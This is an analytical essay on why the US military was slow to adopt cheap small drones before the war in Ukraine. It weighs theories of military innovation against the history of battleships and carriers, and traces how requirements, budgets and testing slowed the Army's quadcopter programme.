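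In January 2014 War on the Rocks, a website on defence, published a warning that a single terrorist could field a swarm of "kamikaze drones" bought off the shelf. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. It belonged to Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of Iraq and Syria, and within months the group's shop-bought quadcopters were dropping grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in May 2017 that some 70 drones had been in the air on one day and had almost halted the Iraqi advance. The Pentagon put the Army in charge of coordinating defences against small drones in late 2019 and published a strategy for those defences in January 2021. Officials had concluded that small drones were a hazard to bases and troops, and bought equipment to stop them, but few seem to have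 concluded that their own infantry should attack with cheap drones too.

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, using Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. The German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies judged that Germany's forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against an enemy with such drones, as Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) report in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. But the Turkish drone weighed well over half a tonne and cost millions of dollars. An army that studied this war and prepared to shoot down aircraft of that size would still have been unready for ten thousand quadcopters.

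Each war therefore gave a different part of the warning, but none involved two large armies using small drones by the hundred thousand.

### The sceptics

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made the most careful case against a drone revolution. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) challenged a common assumption among scholars of international relations, that military hardware spreads easily. They argued that good drones are hard to design and manufacture, and that using them requires infrastructure and organisation. Their summary, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power because many countries lack these capabilities. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), in The Diplomat, argued that drones were also easy to stop, with measures as basic as rifle fire and off-the-shelf software.

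Calcara and colleagues, including both Gillis, tested this view on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare, needed support from costly equipment and skilled people, and did not eliminate close combat. They advised governments to be wary of calls to change their forces radically. Their article appeared in spring 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

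They were right about a good deal. Ukraine's Turkish drones did well in the first weeks of the war but much less well once Russia organised its air defences. Jamming has stopped very large numbers of small drones, and infantry still have to take and hold ground. Both armies have had to create schools, repair shops and whole units to keep their drones flying, as a theory based on organisation would predict.

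The sceptics' argument is weaker for small drones. A footnote in the study by Calcara and colleagues limits it to drones with a take-off weight above 600 kg. Drones that large are hard to design and build, but hobbyists and the makers of phones and toys had already done most of that work for the quadcopter, so a militia could buy one that worked. Using drones still took organisation, but volunteers could start with a few drones and a van. Being easy to shoot down also matters less for a $400 drone whose owner has another. The sceptics' evidence supported doubts about large drones, but readers could easily take it as reassurance about all drones.

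Others argued that better defences would defeat drone swarms. In 2018 the analyst Shmuel Shmuel proposed that the same cheap computing that guided a swarm could aim anti-aircraft guns, making swarms affordable to shoot down. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018), Scharre agreed that drones were vulnerable but argued for the value of mass, meaning large numbers. Both were partly right. Ukrainian gunners have shot down many slow, long-range attack drones cheaply, but each gun protects only a small area and there are too few guns.

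### Could a planner have told good warnings from bad?

A planner in 2016 had good reason to distrust enthusiasts for robots, because of the US Army's experience with Future Combat Systems. The programme began around 2000 and was meant to equip brigades with networked drones, ground robots and light crewed vehicles. The crews would have thin armour and would survive by finding the enemy first. But the network and sensors were not ready, the estimated cost rose far above the original figures, and roadside bombs in Iraq showed how vulnerable thin armour was when crews had not detected the enemy. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, and the Army then wound up the programme, having spent roughly $18 billion. Many of its ideas have since returned in cheaper form, so its forecasters were early more than wrong, though that did not help the officers who had staked their budgets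 on it.

The good warnings also appeared among other predictions and proposals. *Future of Warfare*, Scharre's 2015 testimony to the Senate, called swarms of low-cost machines the next great shift in warfare, but it also listed synthetic telepathy, electromagnetic cloaking, tailored biological weapons and code-breaking quantum computers among the technologies that might matter. When the board published its 2016 study, Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations quoted the passage about low-cost swarms in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, but he picked out a $50 million project for automated cyber defence as the study's most notable proposal. This was a sensible reading at the time, because the board had put its own work on swarms under "stretch problems" and not among the ten projects it wanted started immediately.

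Even Hammes gave a reason to wait. He pointed out that navies had been right to invest in battleships before aircraft improved, and that their mistake was not noticing when the balance had changed. If so, planners needed to know when drones would change the balance, and neither he nor Scharre gave a usable date.

Anyone could buy cheap drones and test them, whereas Future Combat Systems had been an all-or-nothing bet on machines that did not exist. A photograph in *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017) shows that the Army was already flying off-the-shelf drones at its White Sands range in September 2015. A thousand quadcopters at $400 each would have cost $400,000, the price of four guided artillery shells by Hammes's figures. For that sum, plus wages and explosives, a brigade could have spent a summer attacking its own vehicles and learned something useful whether or not the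 forecasts were true.

A planner in 2016 could have known that small drones deserved a serious trial, but not that they would dominate a major war. The case for a trial was stronger after Mosul, where an enemy had openly used them in combat. From then on, the failure was mainly one of judgement, made worse by rules on requirements and budgets that gave officials little reason to act on a cheap idea.

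### What the forecasts left out

These writers came closer to foreseeing the quantity of drones than any other feature they missed. They all predicted "large numbers", but except for Hammes they rarely said how large, and the difference between hundreds and millions changes what an army has to buy. The board's 2012 task force came close when it observed that a war of heavy losses would favour the side with more uncrewed vehicles, if its factories could replace them faster than the enemy could train crews. Drones in Ukraine have operated at a scale "orders of magnitude greater" than in any earlier conflict, according to the Hoover Institution's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*.

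The forecasters did worse on consumer supply chains. They knew that commercial technology would be available to everyone, and Scharre urged the Pentagon to hurry for that reason. But they saw the market mainly as a source of ideas and a few components for enemies. They did not foresee that two large states at war would both depend on parts made for hobbyists, often from the same Chinese suppliers, or that a Chinese export rule could affect both sides.

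They also missed the speed of adaptation. Scharre opened his testimony with the cycle of innovation, countermeasure and counter-countermeasure, and in 2016 the board proposed a "ladder" of red-team exercises in which each side would build on what the other had just learned. But neither suggested that the cycle might take only weeks, with soldiers changing frequencies and software close to the front. A planner who assumed it would take years could agree with all of these warnings and still respond with a ten-year programme.

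## Why armed forces take up some new weapons and neglect others

Before 2022 the Pentagon had warnings about cheap drones, money to test them and at least one senior official who believed in them, yet it did little. No single theory of military change explains this well, and the best explanation combines two. One is that beliefs about casualties and revolutionary technology led the United States to buy a different kind of drone, and the other is that no officer could build a career on the cheap kind. A third theory, about money and the ability to reorganise, explains the Pentagon's choices less well but better predicts which forces would adopt cheap drones first.

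Most of these theories describe change ordered from the top. Griffin (2017) recounts in *Military Innovation Studies* that scholars long looked for the causes of military change in relations between civilians and officers, in rivalry between or within services, or in culture. Studies of change from below multiplied only after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In one of them, Sergio Catignani suggests that improvisation by units in the field can reduce the pressure on an army to learn as an institution. The late start of research on change from below matters for cheap drones because volunteers did much of the early work of bringing them to the Ukrainian front.

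### Battleships and carriers as a test

Battleships and aircraft carriers are a fair test because navies had to judge both within about forty years and historians know how each decision turned out. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship with a uniform set of big guns. It outclassed all earlier battleships, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. Newer naval powers such as Germany eventually gained on Britain because they had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz.

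Carriers were a harder decision because, for years after Britain completed the first one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, naval aircraft were too slow, short-ranged and lightly armed to sink a well-defended battleship at sea. By November 1940 the balance had shifted enough for 21 British biplanes to put three Italian battleships out of action in Taranto harbour in one night. In December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft did even more damage to the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

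Hammes points out that navies were right to invest in battleships early on. A navy that scrapped its battleships for carriers in 1920 would have been weaker for well over a decade, so doubts about the carrier then need no special explanation. This makes the test for a theory stricter, because it has to explain why some navies noticed when the advantage shifted to carriers. The US Navy kept its battleships, built a few carriers and tried them out in fleet exercises. In July 1940, well over a year before Pearl Harbor, Congress authorised 18 carriers and seven battleships, and the Navy never finished any of those battleships.

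### Civilians under threat

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, a 1984 study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, Posen argues that armed forces normally stagnate if left alone. Officers have a stake in the existing distribution of power, and familiar procedures spare them uncertainty. Armed forces change when defeat or a growing foreign threat frightens political leaders into intervening. Because leaders rarely know enough to redesign a force themselves, they rely on a rival service or on "mavericks", officers at odds with their own service.

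His best case is British air defence. In the 1930s the leaders of the Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted bombers above all. German rearmament alarmed the cabinet, and in December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, insisted on giving fighters priority. Meanwhile, Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, tied radar stations, ground observers and control rooms into one system that could direct squadrons to meet a raid. German engineers had an early lead in radar, but the Strategic Studies Institute's *An Army Transformed* (2010) recounts that the Germans used it mainly to save manpower, replacing human observers with it within their existing organisation. The British built a centrally directed network around radar, which helped them win the Battle of Britain.

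Civilian pressure explains carriers less well. The US Navy developed them in peacetime, without a defeat to prompt it. Britain's civilian government harmed carrier development in 1918 by moving the Navy's aircraft into the new RAF, which had other priorities. It did not decide to give the carrier aircraft back until 1937.

The theory seems to fit cheap drones. Before 2022 no enemy had used them to beat the United States or seemed likely to, so civilian leaders had little reason to push the services to adopt them. Civilian leaders did intervene when a war was going badly. In April 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained publicly that getting more surveillance drones to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth", and he pressed the services until they sent more. Bob Work, the deputy secretary who believed in cheap swarms, also had the rank to intervene, but the Pentagon mostly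 responded to the warnings with more studies.

Posen could reply that Work was not acting under the pressure of a crisis. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can decide afterwards whether the pressure was strong enough. The Strategic Studies Institute found that the Army did not move towards counterinsurgency (war against guerrillas) in a meaningful way, even though President John F. Kennedy had made it a personal priority.

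### Officers with the power to promote

Stephen Rosen thinks Kennedy failed because civilians do not run the promotion system. In *Winning the Next War*, first published in 1991, Rosen (1994) argues that armed forces can prepare for a new kind of war in peacetime if respected senior officers lead the change. These officers see that their country's situation has changed, for instance that the United States has acquired the Philippines and may have to fight across the Pacific. They work out a "theory of victory", an account of how to win the next war, and turn it into tasks that units can practise. They then open a route to high command for younger officers who specialise in those tasks. Civilians can speed this up, but mavericks rarely can because their own service does not trust them with authority.

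Rosen's best example is the American aircraft carrier. Rear Admiral William Moffett had commanded a battleship before he took over the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, so other admirals could not dismiss him as an enthusiast. He had senior officers qualify as aviation observers through a short course, so that they could command carriers until the young pilots were senior enough. Britain had invented the carrier, but while the RAF controlled the aircraft, a British naval officer who chose flying was unlikely to become an admiral. pbvinge's *Winning the Next War*, a set of online reading notes on Rosen's book, lists the Royal Navy's carriers and the US Army's counterinsurgency as Rosen's two cases of failure, both for lack of a lasting promotion path.

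Civilians still contributed to the American success. In 1926 Congress reserved command of carriers for officers with aviation qualifications, which made it much harder for Moffett's opponents to close the career path he had created for aviators.

The two theorists also disagree about British air defence. According to pbvinge, Rosen argues that the RAF had already built the command and warning organisation before civilians intervened in 1937, so it could easily add radar. This explains why the system worked. But Inskip still changed how much money went on fighters, and without enough fighters the system would have had little to direct.

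*Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a study from the research institute RAND, tried to turn both theories into signs that intelligence analysts could look for. It compared the theories with the record of the Israeli forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese Army from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay. It found that senior champions and careers open to reformers were useful signs, but that recent failure was only a possible one. This favours Rosen, but weakly, because all three were cases of successful innovation. To show that champions matter, a study would also have to check whether forces that failed to innovate had lacked them.

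Rosen's theory fits the neglect of cheap drones better than Posen's. An American lieutenant who excelled with quadcopters in 2016 had no specialist branch to join or command to aim for. Work, Scharre and Hammes had all left the military. The Pentagon's new autonomous warfare command was still working on career fields for robotics in late 2026.

Large drones are a problem for the theory, however. The Air Force bought hundreds of Predators and Reapers, the remotely flown aircraft used in the war on terror, but for years promoted their pilots at lower rates than its other pilots. A service can evidently adopt a weapon without giving its operators good careers if a war creates enough demand for it. Rosen could answer, largely correctly, that the Air Force absorbed these aircraft without changing how it expected to fight a major war.

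By Rosen's dates, the American innovations he studied took decades: 35 years for amphibious warfare, 25 for carriers and 21 for helicopter assault. He thought innovation during a war usually arrives too late to matter much. Ukraine set up a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, two years into the full-scale invasion.

### Theory first or weapons first

Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) examines why three countries took different sequences of steps with the same technology. From the 1970s, engineers learned to connect sensors, computers and guided weapons so that a force could find and hit targets far behind the front. Many strategists came to call this a revolution in military affairs, a change in which new technology, methods and organisation together make older ways of fighting ineffective.

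The Americans built guided weapons first, as a way to stop Soviet tank armies in Europe. Soviet theorists, backed by Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, studied the American programmes and concluded that warfare as a whole was about to change. They described a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which joined sensors and long-range weapons under one command, but Soviet industry could not make much of the electronics. In June 1982 Israel used drones, jamming and guided weapons together to destroy most of Syria's missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley within hours, yet Israeli officers wrote little theory about such weapons until the 1990s.

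Adamsky attributes the difference to culture. Soviet officers learned to reason from general theory to particular weapons, Americans trusted engineering and took problems one at a time, and Israelis valued improvisation and distrusted abstract ideas. Soviet ideas also reached the United States. In the 1980s, staff at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small internal think tank under Andrew Marshall, translated Soviet research and used it to persuade Americans that their own weapons amounted to a revolution.

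The theory's claim that Americans generally build first and theorise later fits aircraft carriers poorly. In the 1920s, when the US Navy had only a small experimental carrier, its officers were already playing wargames with imaginary carrier fleets.

Culture does not explain much about cheap drones either. A culture that favours building things should have helped with a weapon that anyone could assemble in a garage. Israel had a culture of improvisation and decades of experience with drones, yet it was still unprepared on 7 October 2023, when Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on its border watchtowers. Culture may shape whether a force thinks or builds first, but here it does not reliably predict whether the force will act at all.

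RAND's researchers left cultural theories out of their tests because they doubted that such theories could predict anything. Griffin reports that these theories have since come to dominate the field. He credits much good research but also lucky timing, since after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Western armed forces wanted to understand their own cultures and gave scholars access.

### Beliefs and service identity

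The United States had many drones in 2022, but they were the wrong ones for a war like Ukraine's, and a good theory should explain why. In their 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald argue that better technology made drones possible but does not explain why the country bought remotely flown aircraft instead of conventional long-range missiles, or why its sea and land mines changed so little. They argue that money does not explain these choices either, because someone first has to decide how to spend it.

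Schneider and Macdonald emphasise two beliefs. The first is that military technology advances in leaps and that whoever moves first wins. Marshall spread this idea for decades, partly by cultivating junior officers and civilians who later reached senior posts. The second, which took hold after Vietnam, is that the American public will not tolerate casualties, so machines should replace people in dangerous places. Supporters of each belief waited for a war or crisis to get their ideas funded. Believers in a military revolution had more influence after the Gulf War of 1991, when cruise missiles impressed observers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, influence shifted to people who wanted precise drones that kept crews out of danger, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*.

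The services then adapted these ideas to fit their own identities. Pilots run the US Air Force, yet they led the adoption of aircraft without pilots on board. Schneider and Macdonald argue that the Air Force took on drone missions against terrorists because it has always been insecure about its standing as an independent service. It bought aircraft that also suited its traditional idea of air power, such as the Reaper, which costs around $30 million and needs a runway. A reviewer in Studies in Intelligence (2026), the CIA's journal, found compelling the book's argument that this arsenal is "poorly suited" to a war in which cheap, expendable weapons have the advantage.

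The test of battleships and carriers supports the part about identity. Between the world wars, the US Navy prepared very well for carriers but let its torpedoes and mines decline. Schneider and Macdonald report that when budgets fell, the Navy ranked these munitions last, below aircraft, submarines and carriers. It had to catch up once the war began. The Navy had money and officers willing to innovate, but few of them wanted to build a career on a weapon that is used only once, and cheap drones have much the same problem.

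Reviewers of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* have raised some good objections. One, in *Studies in Intelligence*, is that the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator. The agency is not a military service and has no pilots' culture to defend, so comparing it with the Air Force would have been the best available test of whether identity matters. Rhodes, in a review for the Australian Army's research centre, thinks the book underplays what commanders needed. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could watch a place for longer than a crewed aircraft could. Wes Hutto, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, could not tell whether the champions shaped events or were swept along by them.

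Rhodes's objection is the most serious. Fear of casualties cannot by itself explain a preference for expensive drones, because sending a $400 quadcopter around a corner also keeps a soldier safer. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq in the 2000s gave better reasons. The enemy could not shoot down many Reapers, there were few targets, and killing the wrong family was a political disaster, so it was worth paying for an aircraft that could watch one house all day.

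Beliefs and identity matter more in explaining what happened after 2014. The war in eastern Ukraine showed that a capable enemy would jam and shoot at any aircraft, but the Air Force kept flying much the same ones. Belief in technological leaps may also help explain why American forecasters expected cooperative swarms and paid so little attention to racing drones flown by a person wearing goggles.

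### Worse, cheaper and improving

Another explanation, from business scholars, is that successful organisations miss cheap products because they listen to their existing customers. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School studied makers of computer disk drives. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and cost $3,000, or $50 per megabyte. The new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost $2,000, or $200 per megabyte. Makers of minicomputers, the main customers for 8-inch drives, had no use for the smaller drive, and established firms sensibly listened to them. But it was small enough for a desktop computer, and the firms that sold it to that market kept improving it. Eventually it held enough for minicomputers too, and many of the established firms had started too late to catch up.

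Christensen used the term "disruptive innovation" for a product that is worse by the established measures but cheaper or more convenient, and that improves until it displaces the leading product. Established firms are usually good at sustaining innovations, which do better on the measures that existing customers already care about.

Small drones followed the first half of this path closely. Hobbyists and film-makers were the first to buy quadcopters, which had less range and payload than military drones and were easier to jam. Militants and Ukrainian volunteers came next, and they compared the quadcopter with having no aircraft at all, while American commanders compared it with a Reaper drone.

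Aircraft carriers fit the model badly. They were at first worse than battleships by the established measures and later improved, but they were never cheap, and the leading navies themselves switched to them.

In *Buying Military Transformation* (2006), Peter Dombrowski and Eugene Gholz question whether Christensen's model applies to defence. They argue that the firms in his model fail because a new product finds customers whom those firms do not serve. A defence ministry, however, is usually the only large buyer in its country, and it decides what counts as good performance. If it asks for cheap drones, established contractors will build them to win the contracts. On this view, contractors are not to blame for failing to offer weapons that the Pentagon never requested.

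The objection is a strong argument against the idea that new firms must replace the old ones, but a weaker defence of the ministry, because people within a ministry want different things. An infantry company might want fifty quadcopters within a week, while the officers who write requirements want a drone that resists jamming and lasts ten years, and the ministry usually funds what the officers specify. The quadcopter also improved in a consumer market that no ministry controlled. Christensen's model therefore describes well how the technology developed unnoticed, while Dombrowski and Gholz are right that it was the buyer who chose to ignore it.

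### Money and the ability to reorganise

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a state can adopt an innovation someone else has demonstrated if it has the money and organisational capital that the innovation requires. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The money required, or financial intensity, depends mainly on the cost of each unit and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change its structure, training and habits.

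Horowitz judges a force's organisational capital by how broadly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. Age matters in his theory because organisations grow rigid as they get older. He counts it from the latest change of regime or defeat in a major war.

Innovations can demand much or little of each kind of capacity, which gives four combinations:

| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
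|---|---|---|
| **Expensive** | Nuclear weapons | Aircraft carriers |
| **Cheap** | Quadcopters for scouting | Suicide bombing |

Horowitz's book has no case of an innovation that, like the quadcopter, is both cheap and easy to adopt. Battleships fall in the middle on both cost and difficulty. Expensive innovations favour rich states. Innovations that require much reorganisation spread slowly and give the first adopter a longer lead, but rich states often struggle with them, which gives smaller, nimbler rivals a chance.

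Aircraft carriers are his strongest example. Several navies have acquired them since the Second World War, but few can run them as the US Navy does, with large air groups, escorts and constant flight operations. Most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

The theory also fits drones fairly well if scouting is separated from fighting mainly with FPV drones. Any army can buy quadcopters for scouting. A force that fights mainly with FPV drones needs thousands of pilots, workshops near the front and a quick way to change its designs, so this use belongs with suicide bombing in the cheap but difficult category. Under the theory, young or desperate organisations should lead in that category and rich, settled ones should lag. Islamic State and Ukraine did lead, and the United States lagged. Horowitz told Schneider and Macdonald that the spread of uncrewed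 technology and the ability of armed forces to adopt it "are different things".

The theory concerns what states are able to do, so it does not explain the most puzzling part of the American case. The US Army was certainly able to buy a thousand quadcopters and try them out. A *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies makes this complaint in general terms and adds two more. It says that Horowitz sets the standard for adopting carriers so high that France's *Charles de Gaulle* fails it, and that he ignores quantity, although owning some rifles does not make the Swiss Guard a match for the Chinese army. Ignoring quantity is a serious omission for cheap drones, because an army with a few hundred of them and an army with a few million would both count as adopters.

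The same review finds that organisational capital is defined so loosely that the argument can become circular, with a force judged to have had enough of it because it succeeded. The only way to avoid this is to measure organisational capital independently of success, and that led to a long dispute.

In the 2010 article *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz tested the theory on terrorist groups. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to recruit differently and train people for attacks they will not survive. He found that young groups adopted it more often. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both formed long before the tactic spread in the 1980s, never used it. Al-Qaeda had few established practices to change, and sent operatives to Hezbollah to learn the tactic.

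Andrea and Mauro Gilli, the sceptics about a drone revolution, reanalysed Horowitz's data in *The spread of military innovations* (2014). After correcting the research design, they concluded that the case of suicide bombing does not support the theory. Horowitz had calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counted as 23 years old, and one that existed only in 2005 as one year old, though neither had time to grow rigid. Of the 233 groups, 41 adopted suicide bombing, and 18 of those formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These 18 may have formed because they wanted to carry out suicide bombings.

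The Gillis proposed size as a better measure of rigidity than age, because Christensen had written about large firms rather than old ones. They found that size either made no difference or made adoption more likely, whereas the theory implies that it should make adoption less likely.

Horowitz replied that he had drawn on business research beyond Christensen's, and that his theory depended on whether a group already had its habits when the tactic first appeared in 1981, not on the group's size. He added that the Gillis' size bands were too coarse, since one covered groups of 100 to 1,000 members, and he ran new tests that excluded groups that had disappeared before 1987. Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors' Response* (2015), answered that a founding date after 1981 could just as well measure exposure, since even a rigid group active in the 1990s had seen the Tamil Tigers and Hamas use the tactic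 and could copy them.

The Gillis have the stronger argument. Founding dates cannot distinguish flexibility, imitation and motive, and the new tests did not separate them either. But the dispute covers only one of Horowitz's cases, and the Gillis accept that organisational difficulties slow the spread of military innovations in general, including drones. Their criticism weakens the measurement of organisational capital, and nobody has a reliable way to score an army on it before finding out whether the army can adopt an innovation.

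Their own explanation may be more useful for understanding drone adoption than either measure of rigidity. They argued that groups adopt suicide bombing when their enemy is too well armed to attack by ordinary means. They measured this roughly by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred enemy soldiers. When they included this measure, Horowitz's main variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. RAND's researchers had similarly expected states short of resources to look for unconventional methods. Ukraine was short of shells and aircraft, so it had strong reason to try FPV drones. The United States had plenty of both, and in decades it had not fought an enemy that made it feel the need for a $400 drone.

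### Where the theories agree and conflict

| Question | Where they agree | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Does new technology change a force by itself? | No. German radar is the standard example. | Christensen gives the steady improvement of the product a larger role than the others do. |
| Who starts the change? | People who control money, careers or both | Posen: frightened civilians. Rosen: respected senior officers. Schneider and Macdonald: champions of a belief, in or out of uniform. Christensen: suppliers serving customers whom others ignore. |
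| Does defeat help? | It can | Posen expects it to bring civilians in, and Horowitz expects it to loosen old habits. Rosen thinks failure may only lead to more failure. |
| Does wealth help? | Yes, with expensive weapons | Horowitz and Christensen expect leading organisations to struggle with some cheap ones. Dombrowski and Gholz think a rich buyer can simply ask for them. |
| What explains success with carriers? | Preparation before the war | Rosen credits promotion, and Horowitz credits money and organisation. Posen, Adamsky and Christensen have no good answer. |
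| Why did the United States neglect cheap drones? | Its existing weapons suited the people in charge | No threat (Posen), no careers (Rosen), a preference for other drones (Schneider and Macdonald), poor performance by the usual measures (Christensen), or too much reorganisation (Horowitz) |

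## How requirements, budgets and tests filter out cheap weapons

Even when officers want a cheap drone, the purchasing process can make it expensive or deliver it out of date. Both happened to some extent in the US Army's Short Range Reconnaissance programme, which was meant to give infantry platoons a small quadcopter for looking over the next hill. Nine years passed between the approved requirement and the first delivery.

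In 1988 the Pentagon's first master plan for uncrewed aircraft had already recommended a drone for small units that the services could buy cheaply and in large numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2024). The Army came fairly close during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2002 it worked with a manufacturer to develop the Raven, a four-pound aeroplane that a soldier launches by hand. It introduced the Raven in 2003 and had fielded nearly 4,000 by 2010. American officials could therefore buy small drones quickly when troops in combat needed them, but the quadcopter went through the ordinary process.

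### One quadcopter, step by step

In 2013 the Army approved a requirement that included a short-range drone for platoons, but it planned to start developing the drone only later in the decade. The detailed specification dates from 2018 (Parsch 2024, *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*). The Army wanted a drone that weighed less than five pounds and could fly for 30 minutes, which was reasonable for a scout that a platoon would keep and reuse. The Army added FPV drones to its plans for small units only in June 2023, sixteen months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, and was still working on the requirement for them in November 2024.

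This step delays a cheap drone by years. The drone may also never be put to its most valuable use if the people writing the requirement think of it as a small aircraft. In *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapon Systems* (2025), the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, recommended that the services class some drones with mortar rounds and artillery shells, so that units would expect to use them up and the services would stockpile them.

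The Army pays for its quadcopters from the same account as its attack helicopters. In fiscal year 2023 it spent $6.7 million on the budget line for small drones and $811 million on 38 rebuilt Apaches, according to the Department of Defense's *Exhibit P-1 FY 2025 President's Budget* (2024). The whole drone line cost about a third as much as one helicopter. Each year's budget also fixes how much the Army can buy, so if a drone turns out to be far more useful than expected, officials cannot simply order ten times as many. In March 2024 the Army's list of "unfunded priorities", the things it would buy if Congress gave it more than it had requested, included another $70.5 million for small scouting drones and $449 million for defences against drones, according to Defense One (2024).

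The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for information in November 2018. By April 2019, it and the Army had chosen six to compete, but the production contract came almost three years later. A small company had to stay in business until then without a large order, and each company's design would be old by the time soldiers received it.

Testers compared the drones with the Army's specifications. In February 2021 the Army picked the X2D, made by the Californian company Skydio, but the company still had "integration and documentation requirements" to complete, according to Shephard Media's *US Army picks Skydio for unit-level ISR*. The production contract came a year later.

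Russian jamming then proved a harder test for Skydio's drones. The company sent hundreds of them to Ukraine, where they flew off course and got lost, according to an April 2024 Wall Street Journal article summarised by Babel, a Ukrainian news site. Skydio had developed its drone in 2019 to American communications standards, and company managers said they had not allowed for Russian electronic warfare. If the Army's testers tried jamming, they evidently did not try enough of it. The Army planned to put an anti-jam radio in the second version of its quadcopter, which it would start buying in fiscal year 2025.

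That version also had better sensors and obstacle avoidance. Each improvement was sensible, but together they were expected to raise the price of a system (two aircraft and a controller) from $39,800 to $65,000. Even the earlier price was about $20,000 per aircraft, roughly fifty times the price of the quadcopter that the Defense Science Board found on Alibaba in 2016. However, few products on Alibaba do everything their sellers advertise.

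Security rules account for part of the difference. The Pentagon bans Chinese components from its drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's director told Congress that parts from elsewhere often cost three to five times as much and are usually scarce (Beck (2025), in *Small UAS and Counter-Small UAS*). Since 2020 the unit has kept a list of approved drones, parts and software. It designed the vetting for one or two dozen companies, but by 2025 there were hundreds. The rules take away a cheap drone's price advantage. They also make the drone harder to modify, because the manufacturer has to check that any new radio or motor complies.

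Skydio announced its production contract on 8 February 2022, sixteen days before Russia's full-scale invasion. The fixed-price contract was worth $20.2 million in the first year and up to $99.8 million over five years, according to Skydio (2022). The Army fielded the first drones that November. The five-year figure was a maximum, and a manufacturer cannot build a large factory for orders that may never come. One supplier told the Defense Innovation Board that it had delivered about 1,000 larger drones in a year without receiving any order for more than 100. With orders that small, it struggled to manage its own suppliers, and costs rose.

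### The Army's plan and Ukraine's output

The U.S. Army published a new plan for its small scouting drones in March 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The table takes its quantities from HigherGov's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a copy of the budget entry, and counts two aircraft per system. American fiscal years begin the previous October, so they only roughly match Ukraine's calendar years.

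| Year | Aircraft in the US Army's plan | Drones made in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 414 | 300,000 or 800,000 |
| 2024 | 918 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | 416 | At least 4 million |
| 2026 | 408 | 7 million planned |

Most of the Ukrainian figures come from a deputy defence minister quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The lower figure for 2023 comes from a study by the Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation. Ukraine also started from very little, since the same study found that Ukraine made only 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022, according to Kabachynskyi.

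The comparison is unfair in some ways. Ukraine was fighting for survival, and its totals include single-use attack drones, while the American figures cover reusable scout drones for an army at peace. But the Army's plan was small even compared with American production. Skydio said in May 2025 that it was making more than 1,000 drones a month in California (ASDNews, *Skydio Delivers the 1st Systems for Tranche 2 of the US Army*, 2025). At that rate, it could have built the Army's planned 2025 purchase in about two weeks. The Army later raised its 2025 request to 540 aircraft.

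### Budgets as forecasts

Scharre told the Senate in 2015 that defence spending is a "de facto prediction" about which weapons will be useful. That year the US Navy began laying the keel of an aircraft carrier that it expects to keep in service until 2070. Approving a carrier therefore means predicting that large ships will still be worth having 55 years later. The Air Force was planning a bomber that would take ten years to become operational, and it was still flying B-52s after 60 years. Technology forecasters have a mixed record over 20 years, and Scharre thought that a major disruption in warfare was nearly certain over such long periods.

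Cancelling a half-built carrier is harder than revising a forecast, because the navy loses the money it has spent and has to argue with the shipyard, its own officers and the members of Congress whose constituents work there. Scharre (2018) argued in *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* that existing programmes are "sticky" for this reason. A new idea has no programme office to defend it, no contractors earning money from it and no jobs in any congressional district.

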